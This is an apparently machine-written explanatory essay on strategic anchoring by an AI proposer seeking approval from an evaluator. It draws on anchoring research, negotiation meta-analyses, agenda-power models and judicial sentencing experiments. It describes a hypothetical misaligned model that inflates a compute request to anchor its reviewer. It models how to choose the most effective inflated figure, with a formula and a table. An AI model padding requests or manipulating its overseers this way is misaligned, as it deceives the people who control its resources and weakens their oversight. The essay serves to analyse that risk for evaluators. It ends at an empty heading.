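# Strategic anchoring by an AI proposer seeking approval from an evaluator

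## What does it mean for a proposer to anchor an evaluator?

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment toward a figure, option or answer that the judge saw beforehand. People who estimate a price or a delivery date just after hearing a number tend to give estimates closer to that number than they otherwise would. In strategic anchoring, someone who wants something from the judge chooses what the judge will see first in order to shift the judgment in their own favor. A common example is a seller who opens with a high price.

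The same opportunity arises in AI systems when a proposer seeks approval for a plan, request or answer, and an evaluator approves, amends or rejects it. A person or a model can fill either role. For example, a coding agent is a proposer when it asks an engineer for permission to change a database, and so is a model that submits a research plan to a second model for scoring.

Safety is one reason to build systems this way. Eric Drexler made the general case for doing so, calling the design the open agency model. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt, several generative models propose a variety of plans, and separate critics help to choose among them. Most of the plans are discarded. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a budget and a schedule. The opposite is a unitary agent, a single system that holds its own goals, plans in private and acts on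 its plans. Drexler has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug. The parts of an open agency are roles, so one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them.

Drexler expects the separation to help evaluators, because a plan has to be put into words before anyone else can carry it out. Evaluators can then read the plan, and a poorly explained one is a good candidate for rejection. He expects this, together with small steps and outside monitoring, to make imperfect alignment techniques work better and failures do less damage. The arrangement is supposed to tolerate a proposer that is somewhat misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those of the people the system is meant to serve.

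Drexler explicitly asks for independent evaluation, and anchoring can undermine that independence. An evaluator who reads the proposal before forming any view of the matter is formally separate from the proposer, but the proposal has already shaped their judgment. Anchoring is troublesome because the opening figure can pull the evaluator's judgment toward it even when every sentence of the plan is true and clear. Drexler's model also calls for diverse proposals, which would give the evaluator other figures to compare with the first. A system with one proposer and one reviewer lacks that diversity, even though it keeps the roles separate.

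### A request for computing time

Suppose a model that runs machine-learning experiments wants 600 hours of computing time. If nobody mentioned a figure, the reviewer's own estimate, based on the project, would be 400 hours. The model could ask for 600 and argue for it, but it asks for 1,000 instead, hoping the reviewer will cut the request to somewhere near 600.

Whether strategic anchoring works depends on how much a figure of 1,000 sways a reviewer who would otherwise have said 400, and on what the reviewer is allowed to do with the request. The first step is to show that a number can sway people even when it carries no information.

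### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of the participant, who said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the arbitrary number on the wheel and then gave a figure. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

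People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted the result upward by far too little.

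Their third application is the closest to reviewing plans. A plan usually succeeds only if every step does, so it is less likely to succeed than any single step. Given the choice, people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman interpreted this as anchoring on the 90%, and thought such anchoring contributed to unwarranted optimism about whether projects will finish on time. An evaluator who reads a list of individually likely steps may well become too confident in the whole plan, whether or not anyone arranged the list to have that effect.

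All of these anchors came from an experimenter or from the participants' own arithmetic. The experiments establish that anchors pull people's judgments, but they don't show what happens when someone with a stake in the judgment chooses the anchor.

### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. The judge starts at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, moves away in steps until reaching a value that seems plausible. Since plausible values usually form a range, the judge stops at the end nearest the anchor. The reviewer in the example would start at 1,000 hours, move down, and stop at the top of the range that seemed defensible.

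*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) pointed out that this account has trouble with anchors that are already plausible. In an earlier experiment, anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 had shifted people's estimates for a house listed at $74,900. Any of those figures could have been right, so the judge had no implausible values to adjust away from. The paper proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. To compare a thing with an anchor, the judge imagines the thing having that value and recalls knowledge that fits. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles pictures the whole north–south extent of the United States, whereas an anchor of 200 miles brings only Louisiana to mind. The judge then draws on this freshly recalled knowledge to make the estimate.

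They tested the idea on 32 students in Würzburg with questions about the Brandenburg Gate and Cologne Cathedral. A student might first say whether the gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres (25 metres in the low-anchor group) and then estimate either its height or its width. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ended up 1.75 standard deviations apart. When the second question switched dimension, the gap fell to 0.24. The number was the same in both cases, so the number alone could not explain the whole effect. However, with about eight students per condition, this is weak evidence by current standards.

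Later work has challenged both accounts. One challenge to selective accessibility is *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019). *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) treats selective accessibility as already refuted and tests its rival. If anchoring comes from adjustment that stops early, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Across four preregistered studies with 898 participants, they did not. One of the four was a weaker test, since participants with a time limit answered in roughly half the time but did not report feeling more hurried. However, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found a pattern that fits adjustment better than selective accessibility. For instance, mental load strengthened anchoring.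 And in the negotiation experiments in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), selective accessibility linked the size of a first offer to the size of the counteroffer.

So the effect is far better established than its cause. This matters in practice because the two explanations imply different protections. If evaluators stop adjusting too soon, more effort should help them. If the anchor brings to mind facts that support it, they need facts that count against it. The second possibility is more worrying for proposals, because a proposer usually sends a rationale with its number and so supplies the supporting facts itself.

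### Information, argument, framing and anchoring

If a reviewer had 400 hours in mind and grants more after reading the request, the request may have informed the reviewer rather than fooled them. The model has had access to the data and the failed runs, so its figure is evidence of how big the job is.

The proposer may also have persuaded the reviewer by argument. For example, it might have pointed out that every experiment needs several repeats with different random seeds, which the reviewer's 400-hour figure left out. Such an argument may be bad, but the reviewer can at least check it for flaws.

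Framing means describing the same facts in different terms, such as gains or losses, so that the choice changes. The standard example is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Most respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 lives to one with a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When the same outcomes were described as deaths, most preferred the gamble. In the computing example, a proposer could write that 400 hours would complete the first two stages of the project, or that the same 400 hours would mean cancelling the third.

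Anchoring is the part of the shift that would remain if the reviewer learned nothing from the request, found no argument in it convincing and read no loaded description. Merely seeing the figure 1,000 raises the reviewer's judgment. A single request will often inform, persuade, frame and anchor at once, and the amount granted does not show how much each contributed.

### How much of the movement is a mistake

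Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling every move toward an AI's suggestion a bias. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a wheel spin influenced people's answers to a question about the United Nations. That was an error because the spin was random and held no information about the answer. Most starting points are more informative. For example, someone bidding for a four-bedroom house does well to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door.

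Collins criticises a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. In the second experiment, the experimenters told workers that an AI model was 85% accurate and arranged the practice rounds to match, but the model was only about 60% accurate in the main task. Workers who saw its predictions did worse than unaided workers on the cases it got wrong and better on the cases it got right. Collins argues that it is sensible to rely on a source that appears to be 85% accurate. Collins also says that people who can alter the output of a good statistical model often make it worse, so the usual problem is too little anchoring.

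This seems correct for an honest adviser, but the same experiment looks less reassuring if the adviser has its own agenda. The workers reasoned soundly from false information they had been given, and their answers suffered whenever the model erred. A misaligned proposer with a good reputation could put its evaluator in much the same position. The evaluator's error would then be trusting the source too much, and even a perfectly rational evaluator could make it.

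Similar doubts apply to framing. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that two descriptions are properly equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. People rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" higher than beef labelled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two possible explanations. The usual one is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. The other is that shoppers may reasonably infer from the label that the beef is leaner than most. A proposer that knows people make such inferences can choose wording that leads them to false conclusions.

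*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, and weaker when the number seemed less informative about the answer. Part of the anchoring that laboratories measure is therefore probably people treating the number as a clue. Because a proposer's figure looks like a clue, it could influence an evaluator more than a random number would, and some of that extra influence would be legitimate.

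In the computing example, the reviewer's error is how much further they move toward 1,000 hours than the request justifies as evidence. If the model reports its needs honestly, the request is strong evidence, and the reviewer should probably move most of the way from 400 to 1,000. If the model always inflates its requests, the figure is weak evidence, and a reviewer who moves far toward it makes the error the model planned.

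### When strategic anchoring matters

Two conditions have to hold, and the first is that the evaluator is uncertain. Strack and Mussweiler observe that someone who knows the Mississippi is 2,350 miles long will say so whatever number came up beforehand. In *Knowledge matters*, Smith, Windschitl and Bruchmann (2013) found that participants from the United States and India tended to show smaller anchoring effects on questions about their own country than about the other, and that giving people relevant information reduced the effect. A reviewer who has run the same workload ten times will be hard to shift from 400 hours. Unfortunately, people tend to delegate planning to a model when they cannot easily work out the answer themselves, so evaluators will often be uncertain in exactly the cases where proposers are most useful.

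The second condition is that the proposer's aims differ from the evaluator's. If they don't, an opening figure can still distort the evaluator's judgment, but only by accident. A summary published by OBHDP (2024) describes research on people who ask colleagues for advice. Those who wanted to look capable tended to include their own estimate in the question, while those who wanted an uninfluenced answer left it out. Including the estimate made the final decision less accurate, even though the people asking had no need to want a wrong answer. A proposer with a stake in the outcome chooses a figure that pushes the judgment toward the result it wants, as a prosecutor seeking a long sentence does when naming a number of months to the judge. Even a modest difference in aims is enough. A model that has learned to value finishing its experiments somewhat more than its operators value the electricity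 has a reason to write 1,000 when it needs 600.

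## How much does a negotiator gain by making the first offer?

Researchers have studied strategic anchoring most closely in negotiation, where the person who opens chooses the figure and benefits if it works. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, ran the first meta-analysis of such experiments and concluded that opening figures strongly affect outcomes. They expected the effect to be weaker among experienced negotiators and among people who knew a lot about the item for sale, but found only some support for either idea. Their analysis included just 19 effects, some of which came from figures that were not offers.

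Petrowsky and colleagues pooled far more evidence, covering 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. In these studies people bargained with each other or responded to a written offer. Nobody was reviewing a plan for approval, and both sides had a stake in the terms. The results therefore show how an opening figure affects an opponent who can haggle, and are only indirect evidence of how it affects an evaluator.

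### Measuring the gain

To compare house prices with salaries, a meta-analysis needs a common scale. Petrowsky and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average outcomes by the typical spread within the groups:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. If houses sell for $310,000 on average when the seller opens and $300,000 when the buyer does, with a standard deviation of $25,000, then g is about 0.4.

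That is close to the average advantage of first movers over second movers, g = 0.42. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average first mover got a better deal than about two thirds of second movers.

The size of the first offer seems to matter more than who makes it. Across 34 studies, first offers and final agreements correlated at 0.62 (equivalent to g = 1.56), so differences in first offers accounted for 38% of the variation in final agreements. The correlation does not prove that the offers caused the outcomes, since a confident seller may both ask for more and hold out for longer.

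Experiments that assign the opening offer avoid this problem, and in them an ambitious offer beat a moderate one by an average of g = 1.14. But this average depends heavily on how far apart the experimenters set the two offers. Each additional 1% of difference added about 0.045 to g, so an opening of $1,100 rather than $1,000 would produce an effect of roughly 0.45. In some scenarios, the asking prices were $350,000 and $150,000, and the effects were about 7 to 9. The 1.14 is good evidence that an ambitious offer helps the negotiator when a deal follows, but a proposer could not count on a gain of that size.

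But ambitious first offers also led to more failed negotiations (g = −0.42) and less satisfied counterparts (g = −0.40), where a minus sign means a worse result for the person making the offer. The evidence on failed negotiations is thin, with 13 effects from seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations. Three of the 13 compared nearly identical house prices, such as $325,499 and $324,599, a difference unlikely to provoke anyone. The average may therefore understate how much a very ambitious offer raises the risk of failure.

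| Comparison | Studies | Average g | Range for 80% of true effects | New estimates where a method corrected for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first or second | 28 | 0.42 | −0.32 to 1.16 | −0.13 to 0.32 |
| Size of first offer and final agreement | 34 | 1.56 | 0.29 to 2.83 | 0.82 to 1.44 |
| Ambitious or moderate first offer | 38 | 1.14 | −0.12 to 2.40 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Failed negotiations | 7 | −0.42 | −0.83 to −0.01 | none |
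| Counterpart's satisfaction | 15 | −0.40 | −0.64 to −0.17 | −0.34 |

### Does moving first help at all?

The 80% range in the table shows how much the true effect varies between studies. For moving first, it runs from −0.32 to 1.16, so making the first offer could hurt a negotiator even in an ordinary negotiation. Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that about 84% of the variation between first-mover results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies used more than 40 tasks, from selling a car to dividing shared resources, and most of the variation remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for the tasks' complexity.

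The average is also doubtful because of publication bias. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Petrowsky and colleagues checked for this in seven ways. In one, they compared the number of statistically significant results in the literature with the number expected without publication bias, and found too many for all three measures of gain. In another, they estimated how much more likely significant results are to be published, then recalculated the average as if all results had the same chance.

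That second method reduced the estimated first-mover gain from 0.42 to −0.03. A Bayesian method, which averages over 36 models of how the bias might work, gave 0.10. Two other methods gave estimates as low as −0.13 and 0.32 respectively, but Petrowsky and colleagues warn that both methods are unreliable when results vary this much. The best corrected estimates for going first are therefore close to zero. By contrast, the general anchoring effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* remained large after such corrections.

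The distribution of significant results, however, suggests that at least some of the studies detected a real effect. If there were no real effects, barely significant results would be as common as highly significant ones, but highly significant results dominate. The average effect could still be near zero, because moving first could help a good deal in some negotiations and hurt in others.

The advantage of an ambitious offer over a moderate one held up better after correction. The corrected estimates were 0.32 and 0.56, though the interval around the second just included zero. The method that had reduced the first-mover gain to nothing found no bias here. Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two large preregistered experiments, in which a higher opening offer raised the counteroffer. Those experiments did not test the effect of moving first, since participants only received opening offers and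 never made them.

The stronger result is the relevant one for a proposer, because a model that submits a request for approval nearly always makes the first offer. It chooses only how much to ask for, such as 600 hours or 1,000.

### How an opening offer can backfire

The other side learns something about a negotiator from their opening offer. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter both want the candidate to work in the same city, but neither knows the other does. If the candidate's opening offer names the city, the recruiter can pretend to prefer a different one, reluctantly give way, and ask for a lower salary in return. Experiments by Loschelder and colleagues in 2016, which Petrowsky and colleagues include in their tables, show how much such disclosure can hurt the first mover. In one, first movers gained (g = 0.90) when their offers hid their priorities and lost (g = −1.24) when the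 offers revealed them. In the other two, the loss was large against selfish counterparts and small or absent against cooperative ones, which suggests that it depends on who receives the information. All the samples were small, at 15 to 40 each.

A negotiator who moves first can also ask for too little. If the reviewer in the computing example would have granted 1,500 hours, a model that opens at 1,000 anchors the reviewer too low. Schaerer, Loschelder and Swaab (2016), in *Bargaining zone distortion in negotiations*, found that negotiators with several alternative offers did worse than those with only one. The extra alternatives lowered their estimate of what the other side would pay, so they made less ambitious opening offers. In one of the experiments, moving first helped negotiators with a single alternative (g = 0.63) and hurt those with several (g = −0.49).

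Making the first offer can also hurt a negotiator who doesn't know the other side's limits. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (Maaravi and Levy, 2017) studied negotiations in which one party had perfect background information and the other had none. Each party did better when the other made the first offer. Presumably, the uninformed party risks asking for too little, while the informed party's offer reveals some of what it knows. Most practical advice is more favourable to the informed party making the first offer. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, says that whoever knows more about the range of possible deals can open with more confidence. An AI proposer that has seen the data and the failed runs will often be the informed party, but it has to open with its request either way.

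The phrasing of an opening also matters. In 2020 Majer and colleagues compared first movers who described an exchange as an offer of what they would give with those who described it as a request for what they wanted. According to the tables in Petrowsky and colleagues, first movers gained in all three interactive experiments when they made offers (effects between 1.00 and 1.42) and lost in all three when they made requests (effects between −0.52 and −1.31). The samples were again small. If the result holds up, a proposer that opens should gain by offering a finished experiment in exchange for hours of computing time and lose by asking for the hours.

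### Why the effect shrinks in complicated negotiations

A negotiation over price alone is distributive, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Adding issues can change this. Integrative issues matter more to one side than to the other, so each side can concede on the ones it cares less about. For example, a supplier might accept a lower price in return for a later delivery date. On compatible issues, both sides want the same outcome, as the candidate and the recruiter did with the city.

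Petrowsky and colleagues found that first offers had less influence in more complicated negotiations. Across all three measures of gain combined, the average effect was 1.17 in negotiations over one issue, 0.35 with two issues and 0.71 with three or more. The two-issue figure comes from only five studies, so the dip may be due to chance. The link between first offers and final agreements was also about twice as strong in purely distributive negotiations (g = 1.82) as in those with integrative or compatible issues (g = 0.92).

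One reason is that anchors seem to work only on issues where the sides are directly opposed. In *The remarkable robustness of the first-offer effect*, Gunia, Swaab and colleagues (2013) studied negotiations with all three kinds of issue and found that first offers worked through the distributive ones. In their last experiment, the first-mover advantage was 0.60 on distributive issues, 0.19 on integrative issues and 0.13 on compatible ones. A person who opens on several issues at once also has more chances to misjudge what the other side wants and to reveal information the other side can use.

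Many plans an AI system might propose have several parts, such as a budget, a schedule, access to data and a list of permitted actions. An evaluator who weighs these against one another is probably harder to anchor than one who looks only at the total cost. A proposer trying to anchor the evaluator therefore has a reason to present the decision as being about a single number.

### Power and anger

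Only 11 of the 90 studies measured why first offers work, so Petrowsky and colleagues designed two experiments to compare eight explanations side by side. In the first, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant, a scenario that Galinsky and Mussweiler had made standard in 2001. The buyers could pay at most $25 million, and a scripted seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Before making a counteroffer, the buyers estimated how likely the talks were to fail and said how they felt about the relationship. The seller rejected anything below its opening offer and invited the buyer to try again, up to a fourth and final counteroffer. In the second experiment, 1,069 other people did a similar task, negotiating several issues in the sale of a café.

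Higher openings led buyers to offer more. In the plant sale, each $5 million increase in the opening raised the first counteroffer by 0.32 standard deviations and the final one by 0.50. The corresponding increases in the café sale were 0.22 and 0.38, so the opening again had less influence in the more complicated negotiation. Higher openings also made buyers expect failure and think worse of the relationship, and these effects were not significantly smaller in the café sale. Because the seller never made a concession, the experiments had no true sale prices and used the final counteroffer instead.

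Afterwards the buyers rated statements about the eight mechanisms, such as "The seller is in a powerful position." A mechanism explains part of the effect if higher opening offers strengthen it and it is associated with higher counteroffers. Selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, met only the second requirement. Buyers who thought more about the plant's benefits offered more, but higher opening offers made buyers think about the benefits less. So, contrary to the abstract, selective accessibility cannot explain why higher opening offers raised counteroffers.

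Insufficient adjustment had the same problem. Buyers who faced a higher opening offer reported that they had moved far enough away from it. They had moved further in dollars, but not far enough to escape its influence. People may be unable to observe these processes in themselves, but Petrowsky and colleagues point out that poor measurement should produce no relationship rather than a reversed one. They suspect that outrageous offers made buyers too angry to think about the plant's strengths.

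As expected, buyers saw an ambitious seller as more powerful, and those who saw the seller that way offered more. Of the variation in final counteroffers that the mechanisms explained, perceived power accounted for 44% in the plant sale and 12% in the café sale. Part of what looks like anchoring may therefore be buyers reasonably guessing that a seller who asks for a lot has other buyers. A reviewer has less reason to make that guess about a model asking for computing time.

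Anger was the main explanation for these drawbacks. In the plant sale, it accounted for 42% of the explained variation in how likely buyers thought a deal was, and in the café sale it accounted for 52%. Buyers rated their anger after making their counteroffers, so the experiments can't show that the anger came first. But the result is plausible, and it suggests that anger gives people some crude protection against an opponent who overreaches. It is unclear whether a language model acting as the evaluator would have any similar protection.

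### Counting the negotiations that fail

Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, argues that research exaggerates the benefits of aggressive first offers. According to the Program on Negotiation's summary, some studies leave out negotiations that end without a deal. If an extreme opening drives away half of the counterparts, and the researchers average only the prices the other half paid, the opening will look better than it was. Bazerman adds that study participants may be keener to agree than real negotiators. In slides for a book talk at the Program on Negotiation, Bazerman makes the same complaint about classroom exercises and AI tournaments, and advises negotiators to anchor within the range both sides could accept.

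Leaving out failed negotiations can greatly distort the measured effect of an opening offer. A 2012 experiment by Schweinsberg and colleagues compared openings of £280 and £140. Among the 35 negotiations that ended in a deal, the effect on price was 5.38 in favour of the higher opening. When the analysis also counted failed negotiations, the effect was −0.50.

Petrowsky and colleagues respond to the first objection by treating failure to reach a deal as a separate outcome, which gives the −0.42. The gains are still distorted, however, because they describe only negotiations that end in a deal, and readers are left to weigh those gains against the effect on failure. Their evidence cannot settle the second objection, because 366 of the 374 effects come from written scenarios, laboratory experiments or classroom exercises.

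Whether an ambitious request is better than a moderate one depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a moderate request has a 90% chance of success and brings in 500 hours, while an ambitious one has a 70% chance and brings in 600. If a rejected proposer gets nothing, the moderate request brings in 450 hours on average and the ambitious one 420. If a rejected proposer still gets 200 hours, the averages become 470 and 480, so the ambitious request is better. A proposer that can resubmit without penalty loses even less from a rejection.

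An extreme first offer can also take up time and damage a negotiator's reputation. In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014) told some buyers in the pharmaceutical-plant scenario to open with a relatively extreme offer. These buyers paid 19.9 million shekels on average, compared with about 21.5 million for buyers who didn't get this advice. But their sellers were less willing to deal with the same buyer again (3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.2). In a second experiment, where negotiators had limited time and other partners available, those who used the tactic earned less in total because their negotiations took longer and failed more often. An AI proposer that returns to the same evaluator every week is closer to this second setting, if the evaluator remembers earlier negotiations.

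The best evidence from outside the laboratory is *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023), in which Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues analysed more than 26 million real negotiations on eBay. Lower offers from buyers were linearly associated with lower sale prices. According to a summary by ESMT Berlin (2023), the risk of failing to reach a deal fell slightly as offers dropped from 100% to 90% of the asking price, rose steadily as they dropped to 20%, and then stayed level. The study estimated that the offer that best balanced price against this risk was 80% of the asking price on average, but this ranged from 33% to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the deal. Since buyers chose their own offers, some of these patterns may reflect differences between buyers or between goods.

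On eBay, the seller posts an asking price before any buyer makes an offer, so the buyer's "first offer" is the second number in the negotiation. Even so, final prices were closer to the buyers' offers than to the asking prices. We would expect roughly this result if buyers assumed that sellers pad their asking prices.

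## Does anchoring still work when the other side only approves, amends or rejects?

A house buyer has to pay for the house, can answer the asking price with a counteroffer, and may walk away if the seller asks too much. A reviewer deciding on a request for computing time is usually spending someone else's budget, so they have less reason to push the figure down. Many approval systems also let the reviewer only accept or refuse, so the reviewer never names a figure that could lower the proposer's expectations.

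Rejection also harms the proposer less, because a coding agent can send a revised plan a minute later, whereas a seller who drives away a buyer loses the sale. Human buyers got angry at an ambitious opening offer, but an evaluator that is a language model may not.

Other differences help the evaluator. A large request is less likely to make a model look powerful than it is to make a seller look powerful, and a reviewer can usually demand evidence for a figure, which few buyers can do. Because some differences favor the proposer and others favor the evaluator, the effect sizes from bargaining are a poor guide to anchoring in approval decisions.

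### A model of the anchored reviewer

The simplest description of an anchored judgment is a weighted average of two numbers:

judgment = (1 − w)v + wa

Here v is the evaluator's own estimate, a is the anchor, and w is the weight on the anchor, meaning the share of the distance from v to a that the evaluator's judgment moves. An evaluator with w = 0 ignores the anchor, and one with w = 1 adopts it.

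In the computing example, v is 400 hours and the model asks for 1,000. If w is 0.4, the reviewer's judgment becomes 0.6 × 400 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 640 hours. The model can then offer to accept 600. The reviewer sees this as a concession, slightly below what now seems fair, and approves it. The model gets the 600 hours it was aiming for from the start, 200 more than the reviewer would have granted without seeing a figure.

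If w never changed, the model should ask for as much as it could type. A request for 10,000 hours would raise the judgment to 4,240. No sensible reviewer would react like that, because a request so far from anything they thought possible stops being credible. A more realistic model lets w fall as the request moves away from the reviewer's own estimate. With numbers chosen purely for illustration:

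w = 0.5 − 0.00025(a − v)

Putting this into the first equation gives:

judgment = 400 + 0.5(a − 400) − 0.00025(a − 400)²

The middle term is the gain from asking for more, and the last term is the loss of credibility. The loss grows with the square of the excess over the reviewer's own estimate, so it eventually overtakes the gain. The best anchor is 1,400 hours, which is 1,000 above that estimate and produces the highest judgment, 650.

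| Hours requested | Weight on the anchor | Reviewer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.45 | 490 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 610 |
| 1,400 | 0.25 | 650 |
| 1,800 | 0.15 | 610 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 400 |

A model that honestly asks for the 600 hours it needs ends up with 490, while one that asks for about 950 gets its 600. The proposer doesn't need to predict the reviewer's reaction precisely, since any request between 1,000 and 1,800 hours raises the reviewer's judgment to at least 610. A request above 2,400 would leave the reviewer willing to grant less than the original 400. The best evidence on how quickly requests lose credibility in practice as they grow comes from damages claims in court.

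### Padding and discounting

A large w is not automatically a mistake, because the request may deserve some weight as information. Call the deserved weight w*. The error is then only the excess:

error = (w − w*)(a − v)

Suppose the model's past requests are informative enough to justify a weight w* of 0.25. A reviewer with 400 hours in mind should then move to 550 after seeing a request for 1,000. If the reviewer moves to 640 instead, 90 of the 240 extra hours are an error. If the model picks its figures without regard to what it needs, w* is zero and all 240 hours are an error.

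How much weight a proposal deserves depends on how proposers behave, which evaluators may learn. Suppose every model asks for twice what it needs and the reviewer knows it. The reviewer can halve each request to recover the true need, so padding gains nothing. But a new model that honestly asks for the 600 hours it needs will get only 300, so it has to ask for 1,200 to get enough.

A mixture of honest and dishonest proposers is harder to handle. If half the models ask for what they need and half ask for double, a reviewer who can't tell them apart might cut every request by a quarter. An honest model that needs 600 hours then gets 450, while a dishonest model with the same need asks for 1,200 and gets 900. The cut may keep total hours under control, but it transfers hours from the honest models to the dishonest ones. A reviewer would do better to record how many hours each model's jobs took.

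### Agenda power

A proposer can get more than the evaluator wants even when the evaluator has no bias. In 1978 Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled budget votes in which one person or body alone decides which proposal goes to a vote. Voters can accept the proposed budget or reject it, in which case a fallback budget takes effect. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can extract from them.

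A reviewer might prefer 400 hours and dislike an hour too many as much as an hour too few. If rejecting the request would leave the project with 100 hours, it would be 300 hours short. Approving 700 hours would overshoot by the same amount, so a rational reviewer will accept anything from 100 to 700. With a fallback of 300 hours, the upper limit drops to 500. With a fallback of 400, the reviewer has no reason to accept anything higher.

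The proposer loses its agenda power if the reviewer can amend the request, because the reviewer can change it to the 400 hours they prefer. Anchoring still works, because an anchored reviewer changes the request to 640 hours, believing that is the right amount. Resubmission also weakens agenda power, because a reviewer who expects a lower request to follow a refusal is no longer choosing between the current request and 100 hours.

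When the reviewer can't amend a request, the two effects reinforce each other. Under the falling weights in the table, a request for 1,000 hours raises the reviewer's preferred amount to 610. The fallback of 100 is now 510 hours too low, so the reviewer would accept up to 510 hours too many, or 1,120, and the request is approved in full. Without anchoring, the reviewer would have refused anything above 700.

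An experiment in which people approve larger amounts after larger requests may therefore have measured agenda power. To isolate the anchoring effect, experimenters must let the evaluators name any figure.

### Prosecutors' demands and judges' sentences

Experiments on sentencing meet that requirement. A prosecutor demands a number of months, and a judge with no personal stake sets a sentence that may be higher or lower.

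In 2001 Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler tested how much a prosecutor's demand affects the sentence a judge chooses. According to InThinking's *Englich and Mussweiler (2001)*, a study guide for students, the participants were 19 young German trial judges with about nine months' experience on average. They spent about 15 minutes reading the file of an alleged rape and forming an opinion. They then learned the prosecutor's demand, which was 34 months for one group and 2 months for the other. They said whether the demand was too low, adequate or too high, and then chose a sentence. The average sentence was 28.7 months after the high demand and 18.8 months after the low one.

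The demands differed by 32 months and the sentences by about 10, which implies a weight on the anchor of roughly 0.31. That calculation assumes that both demands influenced the judges equally, which there is some reason to doubt. To choose the demands, Englich and Mussweiler first tested the case on 24 senior law students, who recommended 17.2 months on average. If the judges would have started from the same figure, the 2-month demand did not lower their sentences at all, while the 34-month demand raised them about two thirds of the way from 17.2 months to 34. Alternatively, the judges may have been harsher than the students. With so few participants, 0.31 is at best a rough estimate.

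*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that when experienced judges in Englich's research programme read identical files, their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case, and from acquittal to 15 months in a shoplifting case. An anchor should sway evaluators most when they disagree this much.

A prosecutor knows the case and others like it, so a judge may reasonably give the demand some weight. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack used demands that did not reflect any such knowledge. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They were told that the prosecutor's demand, either three or nine months on probation, was a random number. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand by throwing dice, which the experimenters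 had loaded to give the same two figures. Of these lawyers, 79% said that the result was irrelevant to their decision.

Sentences were higher after the higher number in both experiments. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) puts the difference at 0.71 standard deviations among the 39 experienced participants and 0.80 among the 52 who threw dice. A random number deserves no weight, so the whole difference is an error. This is the clearest evidence that trained evaluators who are free to choose any figure make the kind of mistake a strategic proposer needs. However, the experiments didn't test a misaligned proposer, because the demands were random and no one was trying to get a particular sentence. A proposer who is trying to get one can choose a more effective number, but also risks making the judge suspicious.

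These experiments may exaggerate the effect because they asked participants to say whether the demand was too high or too low before choosing a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that real judges do not have to answer that question, and cite an earlier experiment by Englich in which the effect disappeared without it. But when Bystranowski and colleagues pooled studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, they found an average effect of 1.06 with the question and 0.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the question made no difference. The objection matters less for someone reviewing an AI system's request, because the reviewer's job already includes deciding whether the request is too high.

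Studies of real court files, which Englich also reviews, found that sentences follow prosecutors' demands closely. That alone is weak evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors ask for more when the crime is worse.

### When the evaluator hears a second figure

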